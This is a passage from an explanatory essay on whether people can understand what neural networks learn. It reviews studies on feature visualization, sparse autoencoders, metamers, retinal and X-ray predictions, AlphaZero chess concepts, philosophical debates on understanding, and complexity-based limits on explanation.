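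This matters mainly to someone checking a network from an untrusted supplier, since nobody had tampered with the networks that researchers usually study. But a visualization could also be unrepresentative by accident. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues took an ordinary InceptionV1 and compared the activations produced by a visualization of, say, "cat" with those produced by cat photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, so although they activated the "cat" unit at the end, the network mostly processed them differently from photographs of cats.

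Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They also give a mathematical reason for caution: knowing where a function peaks reveals almost nothing about its other values unless one already knows a good deal about the function. Their comparison covers only units for whole classes, at the end of the network. The account of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 is more secure because it concerns much earlier units and also relies on photographs, drawn curves and a set of weights written by hand. This is close to the approach Geirhos and colleagues recommend, which is to get ideas from visualizations and confirm them by other means.

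### Readable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia language models whose weights were random numbers. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights.

Another language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers measured how well the description identified the words that activate the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control experiment that gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred.

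An untrained language model still turns the same word into the same numbers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only for the word "cat", and that description of the feature will be correct. But the pattern was already in the text, and the network has done nothing useful with it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks largely preserve such patterns in their input, or perhaps strengthen them.

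The scores did not capture one difference between trained and random models. In later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words, which would fit more abstract meanings, while in random models they still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite work on board games in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They argue that a high readability score is not evidence that training produced the features, but they don't claim that the features in trained networks are illusory.

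The same question arises for image networks, which Heap and colleagues didn't test. Researchers can answer it more easily by intervening on the network. Kim and colleagues did this when they improved a transformer's recognition of freight cars by switching off its graffiti feature and others like it. An untrained network could not have passed this test because it cannot recognize freight cars.

Researchers have no settled way to score explanations of image networks. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the language-model method to images. They cut each image into patches and had a model caption every patch. A language model used some of the captions to guess what a feature detects, then used that guess to predict the feature's activations on other patches. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the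 feature scored. The researchers checked the score in a study with human participants, then compared it with established measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds activations and how few features it uses. The established measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. An autoencoder can evidently do well on the established measures without producing features people can understand.

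### Can people predict a unit's response?

A more direct test is to give people an explanation and see whether they can use it to predict the network's behavior. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for units inside InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it as little as possible. The references were either photographs or feature visualizations.
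2. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme.
3. They had to choose the one that strongly activates the unit, so chance was 50 percent.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with visualizations and 92 percent with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without any references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72 percent of the time with visualizations and 91 percent with photographs, and people with experience of neural networks did no better than those without. It made little difference whether the researchers picked units known for clear visualizations or drew them at random.

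So visualizations help, but plain photographs help more. Testing people with photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how networks respond to photographs, which is what the test measures. However, they made the task as easy as they could, and a score of 92 percent doesn't mean that participants could have named what the unit detects. The researchers say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly.

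In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. The researchers then made the choice slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, so that one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more strongly. Accuracy dropped steeply, and with visualizations it came close to chance.

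The participants' idea of what a unit detects was much less useful for photographs that activate it only moderately. This is a serious limitation, because the unit takes part in classifying many such photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues checked that the activations formed one continuous range, without a separate group of extreme photographs, so the trials with moderate activations were not testing some unrelated behaviour. However, their participants had only a moment to study each unit, while the OpenAI group that spent months on ten curve detectors could also explain many weaker activations.

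The easy trials are also flawed. If the weakly activating reference pictures show corn, a participant can reject the new photograph with corn in it without knowing what the unit detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a transformer.

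In the earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80. ResNet-50's score is only 23 points above its new baseline, which is what people can achieve by elimination. ViT-B/32's score is more than 26 points above its own baseline, so it now ranks ahead of ResNet-50.

### Newer networks are not easier to read

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks to test whether units become easier to interpret as networks and their training sets grow. One reason to expect this is that a larger network has more units, so it might not need to store several features in each. Another is that networks trained on more pictures make mistakes more like people's, which might mean that they use more human-like features.

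None of the newer networks in the comparison was easier to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and ConvNeXt and the transformer did somewhat worse. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million weights, while the largest network, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Others differed in design or training, and some had learned from 400 million pictures instead of about one million. Higher accuracy didn't make a network easier to interpret, and neither did making decisions more like a person's. Adversarial training did make ResNet-50's visualizations more useful, but they were still much less useful than photographs.

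Single units may be the wrong thing to test, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because a network can spread a feature over many of them. Colin and colleagues instead tested features that they extracted from six transformers with sparse autoencoders. They also replaced the forced choice with tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. Participants saw a visualization of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words.

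The table gives the median scores for 377 participants. A click on a spot of average activity scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. "Agreement" measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were, with a maximum of 1.

| Network | Learned from | Clicks | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
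| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are newer, general-purpose networks about the same size as ViT-B, and all four did worse than it. A network's performance on practical tasks did not predict how well people understood its features. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features least accurately and described them least consistently.

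Every network scored well above chance, so people had understood something about most of them. DINOv3 scored much higher than its predecessor, so newer networks aren't necessarily harder to understand. Colin and colleagues found that networks tended to score higher if their features were active in a small area, which DINOv3's training encourages, and if the networks grouped pictures into the same broad categories as people do. Agreement with people about finer visual similarities made no difference. With only six networks, these correlations are suggestive at best. The scoring also relies on heatmaps to decide where a feature is active, although a second heatmap method produced broadly the same ranking.

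### Pictures that a network treats as the same

In all these tests, people saw photographs or images designed to activate one feature. Another approach is to find different pictures that a network can't distinguish. A screen produces yellow by mixing red and green light, and the mixture looks the same as pure yellow light, although it is physically different. Vision scientists call such a pair metamers, and use them to learn which differences the eye doesn't detect.

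To compute a metamer for a network, researchers choose a layer, record its activations for a photograph of a dog, and adjust an image that starts as noise until it produces the same activations. Every later layer then receives the same input, so the network gives the same output for both images. If the layer recorded only average brightness, a plain grey square of the same brightness would be a metamer of the photograph.

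*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the main experiments of this kind, which Feather and colleagues published in 2023. They made metamers for more than a dozen image networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, and asked people to sort them into 16 classes, where guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. People could often recognize metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy was close to chance. Networks that process speech gave similar results. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable than the other training changes the researchers tried, but still less recognizable than natural images.

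An explanation of a deep layer in terms of ears and fur could be right for photographs, but it cannot be right for every possible image, because some images without ears or fur produce exactly the same activations.

How strange the images look depends partly on how researchers search for them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, one of two 2025 papers that make this point, describes a gradient-free search for images to which a network responds in the same way. For deep layers of ordinary networks, these images differed more from the original photograph than metamers did, yet other networks classified them far more accurately. The test did not involve people, but the set of images to which a network responds alike evidently contains much besides noise.

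The other paper, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), switched between several networks while adjusting the image, so that it had to suit all of them. Metamers for the deep layers of one network remained unrecognizable, but some of those made for several networks looked natural. Similarly, when Menn and colleagues averaged adversarial perturbations over 270 networks, a recognizable shape emerged. Both results suggest that much of what people can't recognize is specific to the individual network.

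### Do strong networks end up alike?

If the peculiarities shrank as networks improved, people would have less to puzzle over. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world, even if they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. They argue that only a few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, and that large networks are more likely to find them.

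To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues gave both the same pictures and found each picture's nearest neighbours in each network, the other pictures with the most similar activations. If seven of a picture's ten neighbours are the same in both networks, the overlap is 0.7. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks had more overlap with one another. Better language models, which received captions instead of the pictures, also had more overlap with image networks. But the highest overlap between a language model and an image network was only about 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether that is a lot or a little.

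This is compatible with the metamer experiments, because Huh and colleagues compared responses to natural pictures, whereas most metamers of deep layers look like nothing in nature. Suppose ten networks each have a whisker detector that also reacts to a noise pattern unique to that network. All ten will respond alike to every photograph of a cat, but each will also have metamers that don't work on the other nine and that people can't recognize. An image that has to activate all ten detectors will probably contain whiskers. Networks could therefore become more alike in their responses to photographs while their responses to other images remain as odd as ever.

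Networks can agree with one another without agreeing with people. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied transferred easily from one network to another, but people can't see them. On balance, newer networks behave more like people than older ones did. Their mistakes are more similar to people's, and they cope better with scrambled pictures. But tests by Zimmermann and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues suggest that their internal features have not become correspondingly easier to interpret.

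### Clearer at first, then stranger?

Chris Olah, who led much of the work on circuits, has conjectured that as models become more capable, they get harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. As Evan Hubinger reported in 2019, Olah expects very simple models to be easy to understand, and somewhat better ones to use confused concepts because they aren't good enough to form the right ones. He expects concepts to become crisp and familiar as models approach human ability, then increasingly alien as models surpass it and find distinctions that people don't make. "Alien" here means unfamiliar, a weaker sense than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, since people may be able to learn an unfamiliar concept.

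The conjecture would explain why people can name so many features in InceptionV1, but comparisons between networks give it less support. ConvNeXt-B is considerably more accurate than GoogLeNet, yet its units are no clearer. In Colin and colleagues' tests, ViT-B did better than the smaller ViT-S, as expected for networks still approaching the peak, but the newer general-purpose networks did worse than ViT-B. Those networks could already be past the peak, though DINOv3 doesn't easily fit that explanation because it is newer than DINOv2 and easier to read. How a network is trained seems to affect its readability at least as much as its ability does.

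The conjecture is also hard to refute with such data because it doesn't specify how capable a network is at the peak, so a rise, a fall or a flat line could each be part of the curve. A low score in these tests could mean that the network's concept is confused, which would be a defect of the network, or that the concept is alien, which would be a limit of the participants.

Image classification is a poor test of the last part of the conjecture, the alien end of the curve. People chose ImageNet's classes and labeled its images, so a network is rewarded for making distinctions people would consider pointless only if they help predict the human labels. Testing this part requires a task in which networks clearly outperform people and the correct answer doesn't depend on human opinion.

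## Can people learn from a network what no expert had noticed?

Medicine and chess are better tests than ImageNet of whether people can learn a network's unfamiliar concepts, because we can check the network's results without relying on human judgment. Medical records list a patient's sex even when doctors can't see it in a scan, and a chess program's wins against every human champion show how strong it is.

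If a network uses a pattern that no expert knows, and experts can later learn to use it, the pattern was unfamiliar but not incomprehensible. If they fail to learn it, that is much weaker evidence that the pattern is incomprehensible, because the teaching may be at fault.

### Telling men from women by their eyes

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photographs show the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels that branch out from it, and the fovea (a small area that provides the sharpest vision). Doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from these photographs.

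In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), it had learned from about 1.78 million photographs and reached an AUC of 0.97. Here, AUC is the chance that the network gives a random man's photograph a higher "male" score than a random woman's. Guessing gives 0.5.

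Other teams got mixed results. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network that identified sex correctly in 86.5 percent of photographs from the same collection as its training photographs and 78.6 percent of photographs from elsewhere. In the second group, it was right for 85.4 percent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 percent of eyes with a damaged fovea, so it probably relied partly on the fovea. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, found an AUC of 0.80 for a mixed group of clinic patients. The difference between the sexes is evidently real, but how well a network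 detects it depends on the photographs.

Poplin and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted structures such as the optic disc and the vessels, but a doctor still has to know what to look for there. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues set out to turn such hints into testable statements. An early version, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, describes the procedure.

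1. The researchers trained a network to tell the sexes apart, using a set of 4,746 photographs.
2. They used explanation tools to form hypotheses about what differs, such as the number of branches in the blood vessels.
3. They measured these properties in 100 photographs that they had not used for training, and kept the promising ones.
4. They measured the remaining properties again in 400 further photographs.

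The last step guards against chance findings. Someone who compares 40 properties that don't differ between men and women can expect about two of them to pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, but those properties are unlikely to pass again in new photographs.

*Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference abstract about the same project, reports that five of nine hypotheses held up on new data. Men's retinas had longer vessels, more branches, more branching points, and a larger area covered by vessels in one quarter of the retina. The region around the optic disc was also darker in men.

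The researchers then taught 26 ophthalmologists to use the new features. Before the training, they did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards they did significantly better, with an effect size of 2.63, which means the average improvement was 2.63 times the typical spread of the scores. The effect size doesn't tell us how accurate the doctors became, but if scores typically varied by 5 percentage points, it would mean a rise of about 13 points, from 50 to 63 percent.

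### Many weak signs

Each of these differences is small. In the early version of the study, the effect sizes for the darker region, the branches and the branching points were between 0.24 and 0.30. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who judges by one such difference will be right about 55 or 56 percent of the time. Combining five independent differences with an effect size of 0.3 would raise this to about 63 percent, and reaching an AUC of 0.97 would require about 80.

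Poplin's network could use 80 signs, or it could use a few strong ones that nobody has found. Either way, the five confirmed differences probably account for only a small part of what it can do.

Ordinary retinal measurements can predict a person's sex better than one might expect. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study in which the same team measured known properties of young adults' retinas, such as the course of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. A simple statistical formula combining these measurements reached an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas had more intense green and blue and a more oval disc, which fits reasonably well with the darker region that Delavari and colleagues found in men. Anyone can read the formula, though its performance isn't directly comparable with that of networks tested on other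 people's eyes.

Most people can tell men from women by their faces at a glance, and *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* gives this as an example of a distinction that people make easily but struggle to put into words. They combine many weak signs, such as the distances between parts of the face, the contrast between the lips and the skin, and the hair, each of which is unreliable on its own. With enough practice, doctors might learn to see sex in a retina in the same way, though they might be no better than the network at explaining how they do it.

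Few other cases in medicine have gone as far as teaching doctors. *AI-Assisted identification* describes networks that recognize the sex of patients with diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from their eyes. The aim was to find out whether the disease looks different in men and women. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, concludes that methods that search retinal images for anomalies can rediscover established signs of disease without being given those signs in advance. It describes discovering new signs as a potential use.

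A medical explanation can make sense and still be wrong, so it is essential to check it on new patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to patients after heart attacks to prevent deaths, but the drugs increased the number of deaths.

### Race in X-rays

In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that their networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists do not know how to do this. Race is a social category, so it was not obvious what in an X-ray could reveal it.

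The researchers tested the most plausible explanations. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. Breast density in mammograms also gave 0.61. All of these were far below the networks' results.

Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the pictures to find out where the information about race was. A low-pass filter blurs an image, leaving only broad areas of light and dark. A high-pass filter removes those areas and keeps the changes between neighbouring pixels, so a strongly filtered X-ray looks like an almost uniform grey square. The networks could still identify race in high-pass images that people no longer recognized as X-rays. They could also identify it from images of different parts of the body. The information was therefore not confined to one place or one level of detail, and the researchers had no specific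 visual sign to describe to a radiologist.

In 2024, Lotter found a partial explanation in how hospitals take and process X-rays. He changed how much of the body an image covered and the range of brightness it displayed, and the networks' predictions of race shifted. He also compared X-rays from portable and fixed machines. In the two large collections he studied, these technical properties varied among racial groups.

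Suppose a hospital uses a portable machine for 60 percent of the patients in one group and 40 percent of those in another group of the same size. A network that can recognize the machine from the picture can then guess a patient's group correctly 60 percent of the time without any information about the patient's body. This clue would be an artefact in Buckner's sense.

A radiologist could easily learn to recognize images from a portable machine, but that skill would be useless in a hospital with different practices. Lotter's experiments show that such settings influence the networks, but they don't show that the settings account for all of an AUC above 0.9. Neither study tried to teach the task to people. Researchers have therefore explained part of the networks' ability on X-rays in ordinary terms, but they don't know whether the rest has an equally ordinary explanation.

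### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network judges positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that much of what the network represents corresponds to human chess concepts.

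Human concepts may match a network's deeper layers less well. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". But they tested only for concepts people already had, so the lower accuracy can't show whether people could learn the network's other concepts.

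Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the others and tried to teach them. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had probably learned something there that the weaker one had not. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered. In a layer with only three units, the activations might look like this:

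```
                     after move 1     after move 2
preferred line       2   1   0        3   1   1
weaker line          1   1   2        1   2   2
```

The researchers looked for a list of weights that gives the preferred line a higher total after every move. The weights 1, 0 and 0 do this, giving totals of 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the other. Many other lists would work, so the method chooses one with small weights, most of them 0. The result is a candidate concept, a direction in the network's activations that may represent the reason for AlphaZero's plan.

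Most of the candidates were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions. Choosing a suitable pupil removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
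- **Is it new?** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1 percent of the remainder.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The second filter tests novelty indirectly, because it measures what happens in human games. A plan that grandmasters know but seldom get a chance to play could also pass.

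Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
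| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47 percent afterwards. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One of the puzzles shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack the opponent's position. If the opponent drives it away with a pawn, the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around the opponent's king, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste a move. In one continuation, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade beginners learn never to make. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn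 had not advanced.

A chess player can follow this explanation and use it to predict what happens when the pawn is elsewhere, but it explains only one position. Schut and colleagues describe the general concept only loosely, as using tactical threats for long-term aims, and admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four after.

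### How much four players can show

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant. A cruder check, which counts only whether scores rose or fell, gives weaker evidence. Scores rose for eight of the ten concepts where they changed. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be at least eight rises about 5 percent of the time.

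The experiment also had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities, but think distrust of the obvious move is a less likely explanation for players who routinely look for surprising moves. A larger experiment could settle this by teaching half the players one concept and half another, then testing everyone on both.

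An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not ultimately beyond human grasp. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that people can learn some of it. The researchers selected concepts that another player could learn from a few examples. They discarded the rest, which probably included familiar ideas and tricks that work in only one position, but could also have included concepts that nobody can learn this way. They also searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations.

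### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters improved without anyone putting the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues warn that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble old ones. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, developed this idea in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so an explanation limited to existing words will distort what the machine does. They conclude that people should invent words for machine concepts, as they do for new things in science. A good new word has to be general enough to be useful in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

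They tested the idea with a language model, which represents every word as a list of numbers. They added a new word, kept the model's weights fixed, and trained only the new word's numbers, using examples of the answers the word should produce. One such word made the model give longer answers, and another made its answers more varied. The method lets people influence the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn a word for a concept people already understand, such as length or variety, but it is harder to teach people a word for a machine concept.

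People can also name something without understanding it. The unit described earlier adds half of the pixel values in an image and subtracts the other half, in a pattern that looks random. Researchers could call what it measures "blicket", correctly report that a photograph has a lot of it, and even ask a network to produce more. But this wouldn't help them predict whether the next photograph has a lot of blicket, or explain why blicket matters for recognizing cats.

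Hewitt and his co-authors could reply that children learn most words from examples, not definitions. A child who can pick out new dogs has begun to grasp the concept of a dog. The test is then whether people who have learned the word can apply it to new cases and predict the effect of altering a case. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the word less important than the examples. Someone who knows only the word "blicket" would fail the test, and the grandmasters partly passed a similar one without a new word.

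### Can an opaque network explain the world?

So far, the question has been whether people can understand what a network has learned. Philosophers also disagree about whether a network that people don't understand can help them understand something else, such as eyes or earthquakes.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can learn from a network. A climate scientist doesn't need to know how a computer carries out each multiplication to learn from a climate model. In Sullivan's view, learning from a model depends on the evidence that connects it to the world, and she calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

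Sullivan's main argument compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One recognizes skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need attention. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about the patient. This suggests that the network partly tracks what doctors decide to test, so it gives less insight into why people fall ill. The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its designers took its success as support for a biological theory, but it also used grooming and how people pose, so it provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.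 Because the networks provide different amounts of understanding despite being about equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity is not what limits understanding.

The two medical cases above fit this pattern. Delavari and colleagues made the link less uncertain for the retina by measuring vessels in new eyes. Lotter's results made it more uncertain for the X-rays, because they connect some of the networks' success to machines and settings.

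Duede reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing between discovering an idea and justifying it. Opacity is a problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding, but not when they use it as a hint and support the resulting idea in some other way. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. It was right about 78 percent of the time, which suggested the two were related. The mathematicians found which geometric properties mattered most, proposed a formula, corrected it when they found exceptions, and proved a theorem that others can accept without trusting the network.

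His other example is a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. Researchers then found that three known physical quantities explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. In 2019, Mignan and Broccardo showed that a formula with just two adjustable numbers predicted aftershocks as well as the network, which had more than 13,000.

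Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, is more demanding. He asks what it would take for a scientist who uses a network to predict a thunderstorm to understand why the storm happens. The scientist needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, has to accept it for good reasons, and must be able to reason with it, for example about what would happen if the air were drier. All the network provides at first is an argument of this kind:

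1. The temperature, pressure and other inputs have these values now.
2. Later values depend on present ones in the way the network calculates.
3. Therefore, there will be a thunderstorm.

The second premise could contain laws of physics in a form nobody has recognized, or it could be a collection of correlations. Until someone finds out which, the scientist has no explanation to accept or reason with. Good predictions show that the network tracks something in the weather, which reduces Sullivan's link uncertainty, but a network can do this through correlations alone, without containing an explanation.

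Beisbart discusses an apparent counterexample, in which researchers trained a network on the movements of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from the network. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

He accepts that people can learn about causes by running a model many times. In one study, researchers gave a statistical model data on the factors that influence the earth's temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming only when the data included the factors due to human activity. This suggests that human activity caused the warming, but only if nothing else that affects temperature changed at the same time and was missing from the data. To rule that out, researchers must already know a good deal about the climate.

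Sullivan and Beisbart disagree less than it seems. Scientists can learn which factors matter without examining the network's inner workings, as Sullivan says, but a list of factors doesn't explain how they produce the result. For instance, someone still has to explain why men's eyes have longer blood vessels.

People can learn about the world from a network without understanding how the network decides. All five differences between men's and women's retinas could be real even if Poplin's network uses none of them. To test whether it uses them, researchers would have to alter the vessels in a photograph, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network's answer changes.

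## Do mathematical limits rule out human understanding?

A grandmaster's failure to learn a concept from AlphaZero doesn't show that the concept is beyond people, but a mathematical proof might, and Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers look for one. Several theorems now establish limits on what explanations of networks can achieve. But these theorems concern quantities that can be defined exactly, such as the length of a program or the time a computer needs, and applying them to human understanding requires a further argument.

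### How short can an exact explanation be?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A one-line program can print the digits 01 a million times, but if two million digits come from coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. For a network, Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that gives the network's output for every possible input. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator from one language to another.

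No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights, stored in the usual 32 bits each, take up about 100 megabytes, and the program that uses them is short. ResNet-50's complexity is therefore at most about 100 megabytes, and may be much less.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to turn the informal argument about compressibility into theorems. He defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the network. His central theorem states that any explanation shorter than the network's Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant must differ from the network's output on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would give a program for the network's function that is shorter than the shortest possible one, which is a contradiction.

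This rules out a short, exact explanation of any network that computes a complex function. But the theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation will be wrong for at least one input, and ResNet-50 has 256^150,528 possible inputs. Suppose a system separates bright pictures from dark ones, except that it gives the wrong answer for a million pictures of random static. An exact description would have to identify every exception, which would take about 150 gigabytes. The short description "It separates bright pictures from dark ones" would almost certainly be right about every photograph anyone ever takes.

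### How much error does a short explanation need?

Rao also tries to calculate how much accuracy people must give up for a shorter explanation. He considers a function with yes-or-no inputs, whose yes-or-no outputs are chosen at random, and claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs almost always gets at least a quarter of them wrong.

This is false as stated. With ten inputs, the table has 1,024 outputs. Someone could store 614 of them, or 60 percent, and answer "yes" for the other 410. About half of those guesses would be wrong, giving about 205 errors, or 20 percent of the table. The same method works for larger tables, where the few extra instructions it needs add little to the length. Rao's calculation supports the minimum error of 25 percent only for explanations up to about 18 percent as long as the table.

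The corrected result still means that nobody can explain a random function both briefly and accurately. But ResNet-50 is not a random function of photographs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that networks trained on random data may memorize it but never learn to generalize. ResNet-50 correctly labels 76 percent of photographs it was not trained on, whereas random guessing would be right about once in a thousand. It must have learned regularities in the photographs, though we can't tell from this how long a description of those regularities would be.

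Rao describes an explanation that always works for smooth functions, whose output can't change too quickly as the input changes. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and stores one output for each cell. Two input variables with ten steps each give 100 cells, but with 150,528 variables and only two steps each, the number of cells has more than 45,000 digits. Rao concludes that this is part of why models with many input variables are so hard to explain.

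The calculation shows only that an explanation in the form of a table of cells would be enormously long. The average brightness of a picture also depends on 150,528 inputs, yet it can be explained in one line. ResNet-50's weights describe it exactly in 100 megabytes, without any such table. Rao offers another theorem to show that the enormous length is unavoidable, but a function that always outputs 5 is a counterexample, because it is perfectly smooth and has a short, exact explanation. The proof wrongly assumes that a function must change as fast as the limit on its rate of change allows.

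Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to cover a limited range of inputs. The mathematical limits therefore don't rule out short explanations that are approximate or cover only some decisions. Experiments would have to show how good such explanations can be for ResNet-50.

### A short description that explains nothing

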